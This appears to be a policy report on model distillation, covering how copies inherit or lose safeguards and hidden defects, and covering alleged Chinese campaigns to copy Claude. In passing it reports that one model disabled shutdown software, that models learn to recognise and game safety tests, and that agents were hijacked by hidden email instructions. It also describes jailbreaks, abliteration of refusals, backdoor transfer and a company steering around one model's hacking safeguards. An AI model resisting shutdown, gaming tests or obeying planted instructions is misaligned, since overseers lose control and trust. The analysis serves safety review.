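If reinforcement learning usually gives higher scores, why does distillation first make it work better? Javaheri and colleagues answer this with a measure called pass@k, which is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

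pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one model always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@128 are both 50 percent. Another model solves each problem in one half of the test 40 percent of the time and each problem in the other half 5 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is only 22.5 percent, but its pass@128 is about 99.9 percent, because 128 attempts nearly always include at least one success, even on the harder problems.

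In the experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more for large k. Students that received only distillation could solve a wider range of problems, but less reliably. Reinforcement learning then made them reliable. This works only if the student sometimes succeeds, because only correct answers earn a reward. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, a student that makes 16 attempts at a problem will succeed at least once about 1.6 percent of the time. If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 5 percent, the student will succeed at least once 56 percent of the time.

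Distillation and reinforcement learning have these effects because they penalise different mistakes. The distillation loss is a negative logarithm, so it becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher does. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by two correct methods, each half of the time. One student uses the first method 99 percent of the time and the second 1 percent. It is always right, but its average loss is about 2.31. Another student uses each method 40 percent of the time and gives nonsense answers in the remaining 20 percent. Its average loss is about 0.92, so distillation favours it even though it is wrong one time in five. Reinforcement learning favours the student that is always right and does not reward keeping a second method. Statisticians call distillation mode-covering and reinforcement learning mode-seeking. Javaheri and colleagues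 show that distillation on sampled answers is, on average, mode-covering too.

This matters for dangerous skills because an attacker can often make many attempts. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws at home can run a model hundreds of times and test each result automatically. For that person, pass@100 is a better measure of the model than pass@1, and a student that looks much weaker than its teacher in ordinary tests may be nearly as useful. Repeated attempts stop helping when failures set the attacker back or can be detected, as when an intruder is already inside a company's network and each mistake may raise an alarm.

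Javaheri and colleagues compared a student trained on full reasoning traces with one trained on rougher versions of the same reasoning. The full-trace student was ahead after distillation, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the two harder tests. If large models behave the same way, a rival could start from the 71.8 percent that a Claude student reached from summaries and close part of Anthropic's 8.6-point gap with its own training.

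These experiments trained small models on mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. Javaheri and colleagues expect similar results for long programming tasks but didn't test any. They point to developers of larger models who also found that distillation made later reinforcement learning more effective.

### How student size and data limit the result

However good the teacher, a small student can learn only so much from it. Researchers describe such limits with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. For ordinary pretraining, a common form is

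L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. Suppose that E is 1.7, the size term is 0.3 and the data term is 0.4, so that the error is 2.4. More data can shrink the last term towards zero, but the error can't fall below 2.0 unless the model grows as well.

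*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) presents a law that predicts how well a student will do from the total computing budget and how the developer divides it between teacher and student. If a good teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary pretraining for the same amount of computation, but only up to a budget that grows with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, ordinary pretraining does at least as well. If the developer must first train the teacher and wants only one student, it is better off training the student directly.

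An unauthorised copier is always in the favourable case, since somebody else has paid to train the teacher. The teacher's outputs save the copier computation, but the student's size still limits how capable the copy can be. A copier with a lot of computing power also gains less from a teacher than one with little, if both train students of the same size. The law doesn't establish where these limits lie for a copier of today's models, because Busbridge and colleagues studied word-level distillation during pretraining, while a copier who works through an API trains on text after pretraining.

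DeepSeek's students show the effect of size more directly, since all of them were trained on the same examples. On the AIME, the Qwen students scored 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, 69.7 percent with 14 billion, and 72.6 percent with 32 billion. The two smallest scored lowest even though they started as specialised mathematics models, which should have helped them. Most of the gain from size came below 14 billion parameters, but a harder test might have separated the two largest students more clearly.

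### Long tasks and skills that lag

A small weakness matters more when a task has many steps. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time, its student gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. Over 10 steps, the teacher succeeds about 95 percent of the time and the student about 90 percent. Over 200 steps, the teacher succeeds about 37 percent of the time and the student about 13 percent. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the decline may be less steep. But distillation may not transfer this skill well, because the teacher's transcripts show situations that the teacher got itself into, and a weaker student will get into others. Reinforcement learning helps because the student practises on its own mistakes.

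Models on the market show results consistent with this. *Introducing SWE-2*, by the US company Cognition (2026), presents a programming model that the company built from Kimi K3. US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work through a computer's command line, K3 scores 88.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 91.4 percent. On DeepSWE, another programming test, K3 is slightly ahead, with 68.5 percent against 67.4. But on the newer Terminal-Bench 4, K3 scores 21.5 percent and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8 percent.

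K3 matches a leading model on some tests but gets less than half its score on another. Like other comparisons of finished models, this one can't show how much distillation contributed. And when every strong model scores around 90 percent on a test, the test can't show how far apart they are. Still, the mixed results suggest that one close score isn't enough to conclude that a follower has copied everything a leader can do.

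Cognition then trained K3 further with reinforcement learning, although Moonshot had already used a lot of it. Scores rose by about 5 points on each of the four tests Cognition reports. On FrontierCode, Cognition's own test, the further-trained model came within a point of Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 27.3 percent, still about half of Fable 5.1's score. A company that had no part in making K3 could therefore improve it once the weights were public, but only modestly on the test where it trailed Fable 5.1 the most.

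### What the experiments leave open about a frontier rival

The students in the combined experiments had at most 3 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, over 900 times as many. A student of that size can become much more capable and has probably already learned most of the facts its teacher has, which removes the obstacle that Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023. But it also learns better without a teacher, so it may depend less on one. These effects work in opposite directions, and small experiments can't show which is larger.

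Gudibande and colleagues note that a model trained only to imitate a teacher should at best roughly match it. Reinforcement learning removes this limit, because it rewards right answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. A rival could therefore use distillation to get near the leader, then reinforcement learning to overtake it on some tasks. The rival could also use the teacher to grade its own model's attempts. Gudibande and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it, and neither did Javaheri and colleagues.

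The published scores are also weak evidence about the most worrying skills. Solving competition problems or repairing known faults in Python projects is different from finding an unknown flaw in an operating system and building a working attack on it. Anthropic's experiment also didn't use the company's strongest model as the teacher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the teacher, Opus 4.8, concludes that it did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

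None of these experiments measures the copying time. All but one of the main experiments began with a teacher that the researchers ran themselves or with data that was already public, so they skipped the work of opening accounts, avoiding detection and paying for the answers. The exception was a small part of one study, in which Javaheri and colleagues used commercial models but avoided the companies' strongest ones. A student model's final score also doesn't show whether using the teacher saved two weeks or a year.

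A developer could answer some of these questions before releasing a model. It already has the teacher, pretrained students of several sizes, and tests for hacking and biology. It could train one student with reinforcement learning alone and another with reinforcement learning plus the new model's answers, and compare how much computation each needed to reach a dangerous level of skill. The result wouldn't account for whatever a rival does differently, but it would give reviewers an estimate of how much the release would help a copier. Reviewers could ask for this estimate along with the other test results.

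## Whether safeguards and defects pass to the copy

Reviewers approve a model together with its safeguards after testing it, and they may also have checked its behaviour for defects. A copy can have much of the model's skill without those safeguards. It can also have the original's defects, including ones the reviewers missed.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Some safeguards aren't part of the model. A developer that serves a model through its own API can run a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can also watch accounts for suspicious patterns and check who its customers are. Distillation doesn't copy these safeguards, because the student trains only on the teacher's answers. A rival that wants filters has to build its own, and if it publishes its model's weights, it can't make other people use those filters.

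Refusal training does change the weights, so a student can in principle learn refusals from the teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers deliberately tried this with a teacher steered so strongly towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned the safety behaviour without the excessive caution. But in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became less safe after training on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, although attackers got past o1-mini's own refusals only 3.1 percent of the time.

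A copier who leaves refusals out of the training data may even make the student less likely to refuse than it was before. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more willing to comply with harmful requests. These results fit the Frontier Model Forum's assertion that distilled models learn little or none of their source's safety training, at least when the copier makes no effort to preserve it.

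Even a copy with good refusals may lose them once its weights are public. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away or remove them more directly with a technique called abliteration. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse those models.

### Tests of models from followers

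In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

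CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the results do not reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. MeriTalk quotes CAISI's warning that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations."

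The results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, were more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose and tried them directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

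CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

Some of the gap in these comparisons may come from filters rather than refusal training. CAISI tested the closed US models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run on a user's own servers. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face.

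Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company network, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and US testing bodies. CAISI (2026) published results on DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost, but none on its safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but almost none under adversarial prompting. They add that nobody can patch downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

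AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In other tests, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once.

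Good scores may also overstate how safe a model is, because a model that refuses a request because it recognises a test might comply elsewhere. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models.

### Why weak safeguards don't prove copying

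Weak safeguards do not by themselves show that a developer distilled its model, because a developer that does little safety work will produce a model with weak safeguards whether or not it uses a teacher. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had published safety results that matched the specific model, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, so the count is a better measure of disclosure than of safety work.

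Weak safeguards are weak evidence of distillation if they are almost as common in models that weren't distilled. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of distilled models have weak safeguards, and so do 70 percent of models whose developers used no outside teacher. Someone who initially thinks a model is equally likely to belong to either group should raise the probability of distillation only to 53 percent after seeing weak safeguards, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53. Strong safeguards don't rule out distillation, since a developer that copies a model can add its own.

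The follower's own data and training also affect how its model behaves. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English. That pattern is unlikely to have come from an American teacher model.

### How defects pass through harmless text

Some defects are visible in the teacher's answers. If the teacher writes insecure code, a student trained on that code will tend to write insecure code too, unless the copier removes the bad examples. But removing them doesn't always prevent the defect from passing to the student, because of an effect called subliminal learning.

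Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025, after instructing a teacher model to prefer owls, having it write sequences of numbers, and training a student model on those sequences. The student then preferred owls too, although its training data never mentioned them. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note that this happened when teacher and student started from the same base model weights, but not when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and a Qwen model the student. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding on Qwen2.5-7B, with somewhat different numbers.

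A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring a trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how small changes in the weights affect the output. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its first change in weights is

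Δθ = η JᵀJδ

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes:

δ · Δθ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, and it is positive whenever the trait affects the output at all. So even a prompt about numbers can move the student's weights towards the owl-loving teacher's. If the student has a different base model, the same change in output may require quite different changes in its weights, so there is no longer a reason to expect it to acquire the trait. The calculation covers only one small training step and doesn't show how strong the resulting trait will be.

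Experiments in 2026 tested more worrying traits, again with teachers and students that shared a base. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' refusals by altering their internal activity, then trained students on the teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as harmful medical advice. They then trained students on the teachers' responses to unrelated harmless prompts, after filtering out any harmful responses. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the game, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences.

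| Teacher's defect | Student's training data | Rate without the defect | Teacher's rate | Student's rate | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests (Llama-2) | Harmless answers | 2% | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Complies with harmful requests (Qwen2.5) | Harmless answers | 6% | 92% | 60% | 61% |
| Gives harmful responses (Llama-3.1) | Harmless answers | 6.7% | 83.3% | 57.6% | 66% |
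| Gives harmful responses (Llama-3.1) | Mathematics solutions | 6.7% | 83.3% | 25.6% | 25% |
| Cheats at chess (Qwen3.6) | Number sequences | 10.9% | 100% | 58.3% | 53% |

The last column divides the student's increase by the teacher's increase. The most strongly altered teachers, shown in the first two rows, started at 1 and 4 percent. Milder damage didn't always pass to the student. One Llama-2 teacher complied with 45 percent of harmful requests, but its student complied with only 5 percent.

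The type of training data matters too. Mathematics solutions passed on much less of the defect than general answers did, even though there were over six times as many. Code might behave more like mathematics, though Askin and colleagues didn't test this. If it does, a rival that copies only programming skills would inherit less of the defect.

The chess result is weaker evidence about copying through an API, because that student also trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. Dubiński and colleagues used the same kind of data to transfer a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and the student did the same for 23.5 percent of those prompts and for no prompts with male names. They also transferred a version of the backdoor through text alone, but used 4.5 million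 number sequences instead of 90,000.

### How far defects pass to a different base model

A rival usually has its own base model, so the most relevant experiments use a teacher and student with different bases. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether animal preferences pass from teacher to student in small open models. When both were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group whose teachers lacked that preference. The median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, only 14 percent of students passed this threshold, with a median increase of 2.5 points. So the effect doesn't require a shared base, but it is much weaker without one.

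*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds that transfer is weaker between different models, because much of the signal is specific to the model that produced it. But experiments with number sequences may understate the risk to a rival, because the data a copier collects is closer to ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after the researchers had filtered out obvious references to those preferences.

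The effect can also disappear when the training method changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of numbers added to the model, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when the testers left them out. LoRA isn't always necessary, since Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. But the results give little reason to expect a large rival with its own base to inherit most of a teacher's hidden defects.

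### What a defect in the teacher means for a review

If reviewers find a defect before release and the developer repairs it, people who later copy the model will train on the repaired version's answers. The review can benefit users of the copy even if the copier's government requires no testing. This works only if the repair comes before outsiders get access, because a later repair doesn't change the answers copiers have already saved.

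Whether a defect passes to the copy also depends on how the developer repairs it. A filter that blocks harmful answers leaves the defect in the weights, and Askin and colleagues' experiments show that the remaining answers can still pass it on. Retraining the model is a better remedy. In the same experiments, misbehaving student models trained with a well-behaved teacher returned almost to normal. These students shared the teacher's base model, so a repaired model might do less for a rival's copy built on a different base.

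A missed defect is most likely to spread within the developer's own range of models. A company that distils its large model into cheaper versions may start from the same base model, have access to the large model's full output probabilities and train on many more answers than an outsider could buy. Checking a new model's training data for harmful content is not enough, so reviewers should also ask which models produced the data. If a defect is later found in one of those models, reviewers should test the new model for it again.

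### Judging a model without its safeguards

If copies lose the safeguards, reviewers can judge a model as if its safeguards will be absent after the copying time. This is a useful worst case, but it can overstate the harm that a release adds.

Let u be the monthly harm that people would do with the full capability and no safeguards. Let r be the fraction of that harm that remains when the developer's safeguards are on, and q the fraction that a copy makes possible. As in the delay formula, d is the copying time and f is the independent catch-up time. Assume that the copy arrives first, and that once the independent rival arrives, the release adds no further harm. Then

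extra harm from release = u × [r × f + q × (f − d)]

In an invented example with r = 0.1, d = 4 and f = 8, reviewers who ignore copying would estimate the extra harm at 0.8u. If the copy has the full capability and no safeguards, the extra harm is 4.8u, six times as much. If the copy adds only half as much harm, the total is 2.8u. If the independent rival arrives in month five instead of month eight, the total is only 1.5u even with a complete copy. Reviewers therefore need to estimate q and f as well as the copying time.

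One reason q may be small is that the developer's filters keep dangerous answers out of the copier's training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation for K3's weak hacking scores. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build working attacks from known flaws, K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 never reached the highest level of attack, which the US models reached on 20 of 41 tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that work. If this explanation is right, a developer's filter limits the abilities of a copied model even though the filter itself can't be copied.

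But K3 trailed by a similar proportion on Terminal-Bench 4, which covers general command-line work, so it may be worse at hard tasks in general. A rival could also build hacking skill without the missing examples, using ordinary programming ability and its own reinforcement learning. In the British and US tests, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts.

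Another objection is that most people will keep using the original, with its safeguards. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had been downloaded from Hugging Face less than 5 percent as often as gpt-oss had at the same point. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria mostly used closed models to plan attacks.

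This may change as open models spread. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, and Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes Chinese open-weight models as increasingly popular. The average user's choice of model is also a poor guide to risk when a few attackers could do great damage, because a skilled group needs only one copy and can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. For common crimes such as fraud, total harm depends on how many people take part, so the safeguards on the most popular model matter more.

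Evaluators already follow part of this recommendation. In the K3 comparison, they switched off the closed US models' filters to measure what those models could do. But CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment left refusal training in place for every model, so it could have missed abilities that a model refused to use. A fuller test would also include a version without refusal training. Reviewers could then ask whether defenders will be ready for that version by the time a copy is likely to exist.

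## Copying campaigns detected by developers and governments

To estimate the copying time, reviewers need to know how soon rivals start copying a new model and which of its skills they want. Developers can learn some of this from their records of requests to their models. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of copying campaigns, in February and September 2026.

### Anthropic's February disclosure

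In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It counted over 16 million exchanges between Claude and the three companies through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange seems to mean one request and Claude's answer.

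MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, roughly four-fifths of the total. It concentrated on agentic coding and on using and coordinating tools. Moonshot was responsible for over 3.4 million exchanges, which targeted a wider range of capabilities, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.

DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude. It collected Claude's reasoning on many kinds of tasks and had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

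These targets do not include hacking or biology, the skills that most worry reviewers. The three companies seem to have sought the skills their customers pay for.

### Seven companies by September

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The campaigns mostly targeted the reasoning of Anthropic's Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. The daily averages in the table assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

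| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Main use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning on programming and long tasks, to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Answering its own customers' requests, and saving some of the answers for training |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning, and answering some customers' requests |
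| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Mostly cleaning up reasoning it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Redoing its own users' programming sessions |
| SenseTime | no count | not given | – | Training on conversations it bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | no count | not given | – | Reselling access to Claude, apparently to collect the conversations |

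The three companies from February are among these seven, so Anthropic has accused seven companies in all. It describes them in six case studies, because SenseTime and MiniMax share one, and gives exchange counts for five of the companies. Those counts add up to about 190 million. They cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, and two companies have no count, so the sum is not a total for the year.

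Anthropic had already published a smaller figure for Alibaba. In a letter to US senators on June 10, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That period overlaps with the later count's, so we can't add the two figures. If the June count was complete, more than 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after June 5, at over 2 million a day. Either Alibaba copied much faster after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic.

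The rise from 16 million exchanges in February to 190 million in September doesn't show that copying grew twelvefold. Anthropic improved its detection during the year, and it doesn't say how long a period the February figure covers.

Some of the activity was engineering work rather than distillation in the usual sense. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its software for developing models, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and to help with research on model architecture. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and run the training. A review that delays the release of a strong programming model also delays the engineering help rivals can get from it, although they can keep using the previous model.

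Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anyone who tests a follower's model through the follower's own service may therefore be measuring some answers that another model wrote. Nobody has shown that this affected a published score. Testers can avoid the risk by running downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025.

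### What OpenAI, Google and US agencies reported

Anthropic's competitors have made similar complaints. OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and wrote to the US House committee on competition with China about it in 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google described distillation of its models in a 2026 threat report. Toner told the Senate that all three US companies considered the copying a breach of their terms of service because the copiers were training competing models.

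On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory, AA26-251A. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Anthropic's reports name all of these except StepFun, and also name Xiaomi and SenseTime. Together, the agencies and Anthropic have accused eight companies.

According to MeriTalk, the agencies say that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, including from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that DeepSeek allegedly used 12 US models to make training data for R1 and at least one other model, and that Moonshot allegedly used 18 to train Kimi K2 and K3.

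If Moonshot did use 18 teacher models, it didn't depend heavily on any one of them. Holding back a single new model for review would then deprive a copier only of what that model does better than others on the market. That loss may be small for ordinary programming but large for a skill that only the new model has.

The agencies also claim that distillation campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They don't allege that Beijing runs the campaigns. CyberScoop reports that political leaders tacitly encourage the practice without directing it, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) says the government was likely aware of it.

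### How soon copying starts

MiniMax's campaign, described in the February disclosure, is the most useful case for a review because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A company that can switch this quickly already has its prompts, accounts and training software in place. It can start copying a new model's answers almost as soon as the model is released, so the copying time in the delay formula includes hardly any preparation.

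It is harder to establish when the copying time ends. Anthropic says it was able to follow MiniMax's campaign from generating data to launching the finished model, but it hasn't published how long that took. Reviewers would find this number more useful than any count of exchanges, and they could ask for it. A developer that has watched rivals copy its last model has the best evidence of how fast they might copy the next one.

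According to the September report, Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, and Zhipu was collecting the model's reasoning in June. Alibaba's campaign used the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and continued until July. An older model is evidently still worth copying after a better one appears, perhaps because the copier has already learned how to get good training data from it.

Anthropic detected no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. We would expect this if distillation requires access to the model, and it is the clearest sign in the report that restricting access is effective against distillation. However, Anthropic may have missed some attempts, and at least one unauthorised group got into Mythos through a vendor.

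### Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills

According to the opening of the September report, only one of its cases, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The opening doesn't name the company, but the Zhipu case study is the only one that mentions an attempt on Fable.

While preparing to release GLM-5.3, Zhipu wanted to improve the model's hacking ability. Its researchers used public collections of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. They needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that GLM could train on the solutions, and they tried Fable first.

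Fable has stricter safeguards against hacking requests than Anthropic's other public models. These safeguards made Fable's answers less useful to Zhipu, which eventually gave up on the model. Zhipu turned to the leading model of another US company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

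The safeguards kept some dangerous material out of Zhipu's training data, but Zhipu still got solutions from somebody else's model. There is no way to tell how much those solutions contributed to the attacks that GLM-5.3 later completed in Irregular's tests. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Zhipu sent to Fable or what share of them the safeguards blocked. It also has an obvious interest in reporting that its own safeguards worked and a competitor's didn't.

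If the account is right, strong filters on one model mostly protect the skills that only that model has, because copiers can get any shared skill from whichever model has the weakest filters. This is a reason to review comparable models to the same standard and to check whether a developer's older models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, are easier to copy.

Filters on hacking requests may also be too narrow. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help someone acquire dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. The September report gives no figures for this. The claim doesn't rule out the suggestion that K3 is weak at hacking because Claude's filters left gaps in its training data. A distilled model could gain some hacking skill from general reasoning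 but still lack what it would have learned from worked examples of attacks.

US officials say Fable was copied a second time, more successfully. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot on July 22 of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3. The agencies repeated the accusation in a September report. Anthropic published its own report two days later, and its case study on Moonshot doesn't mention Fable. It says the vast majority of the customer requests in the ten-day sample went to Opus.

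Both accounts may be true. The government could have information that Anthropic lacks or left out, for example about access through another company's cloud service, and Moonshot could have bought conversations with Fable from a reseller. But Anthropic had strong reasons to report a successful copying of its best public model, so its silence makes the accusation less certain. The case matters because K3 is the example that critics of review cite most. If Moonshot built K3 without much help from Fable, tighter restrictions on Fable would have made little difference to K3.

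### How far the records can be trusted

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence". In February it relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched that company's published product plans.

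These findings are specific enough that the named companies could easily refute them if they had a different explanation and were willing to open their records. But outsiders can't check the findings, because only Anthropic and its partners hold the data. The advisory and the complaints from OpenAI and Google provide some corroboration, though the advisory isn't fully independent, since the agencies may have relied partly on what the US companies told them.

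Anthropic's claim that a company copied Claude is more reliable than its figure for how much the company copied. Several of the accused companies used the same resellers, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had linked to Alibaba. In such cases Anthropic must decide which company each request came from, and it doesn't publish an error rate for these decisions.

Even a perfect count of exchanges would be a poor measure of the capability a copier gained. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers it passed to its customers, but perhaps not all, so some of its 23 million exchanges may never have become training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it already had. An agent may also send dozens of requests to finish one programming task. If each task took 50 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million tasks.

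Anthropic's figures also understate the copying, because it has no counts for conversations that companies bought from vendors and leaves out everything the copiers took from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A few well-chosen exchanges may also be more useful than millions of routine ones. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation gave a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

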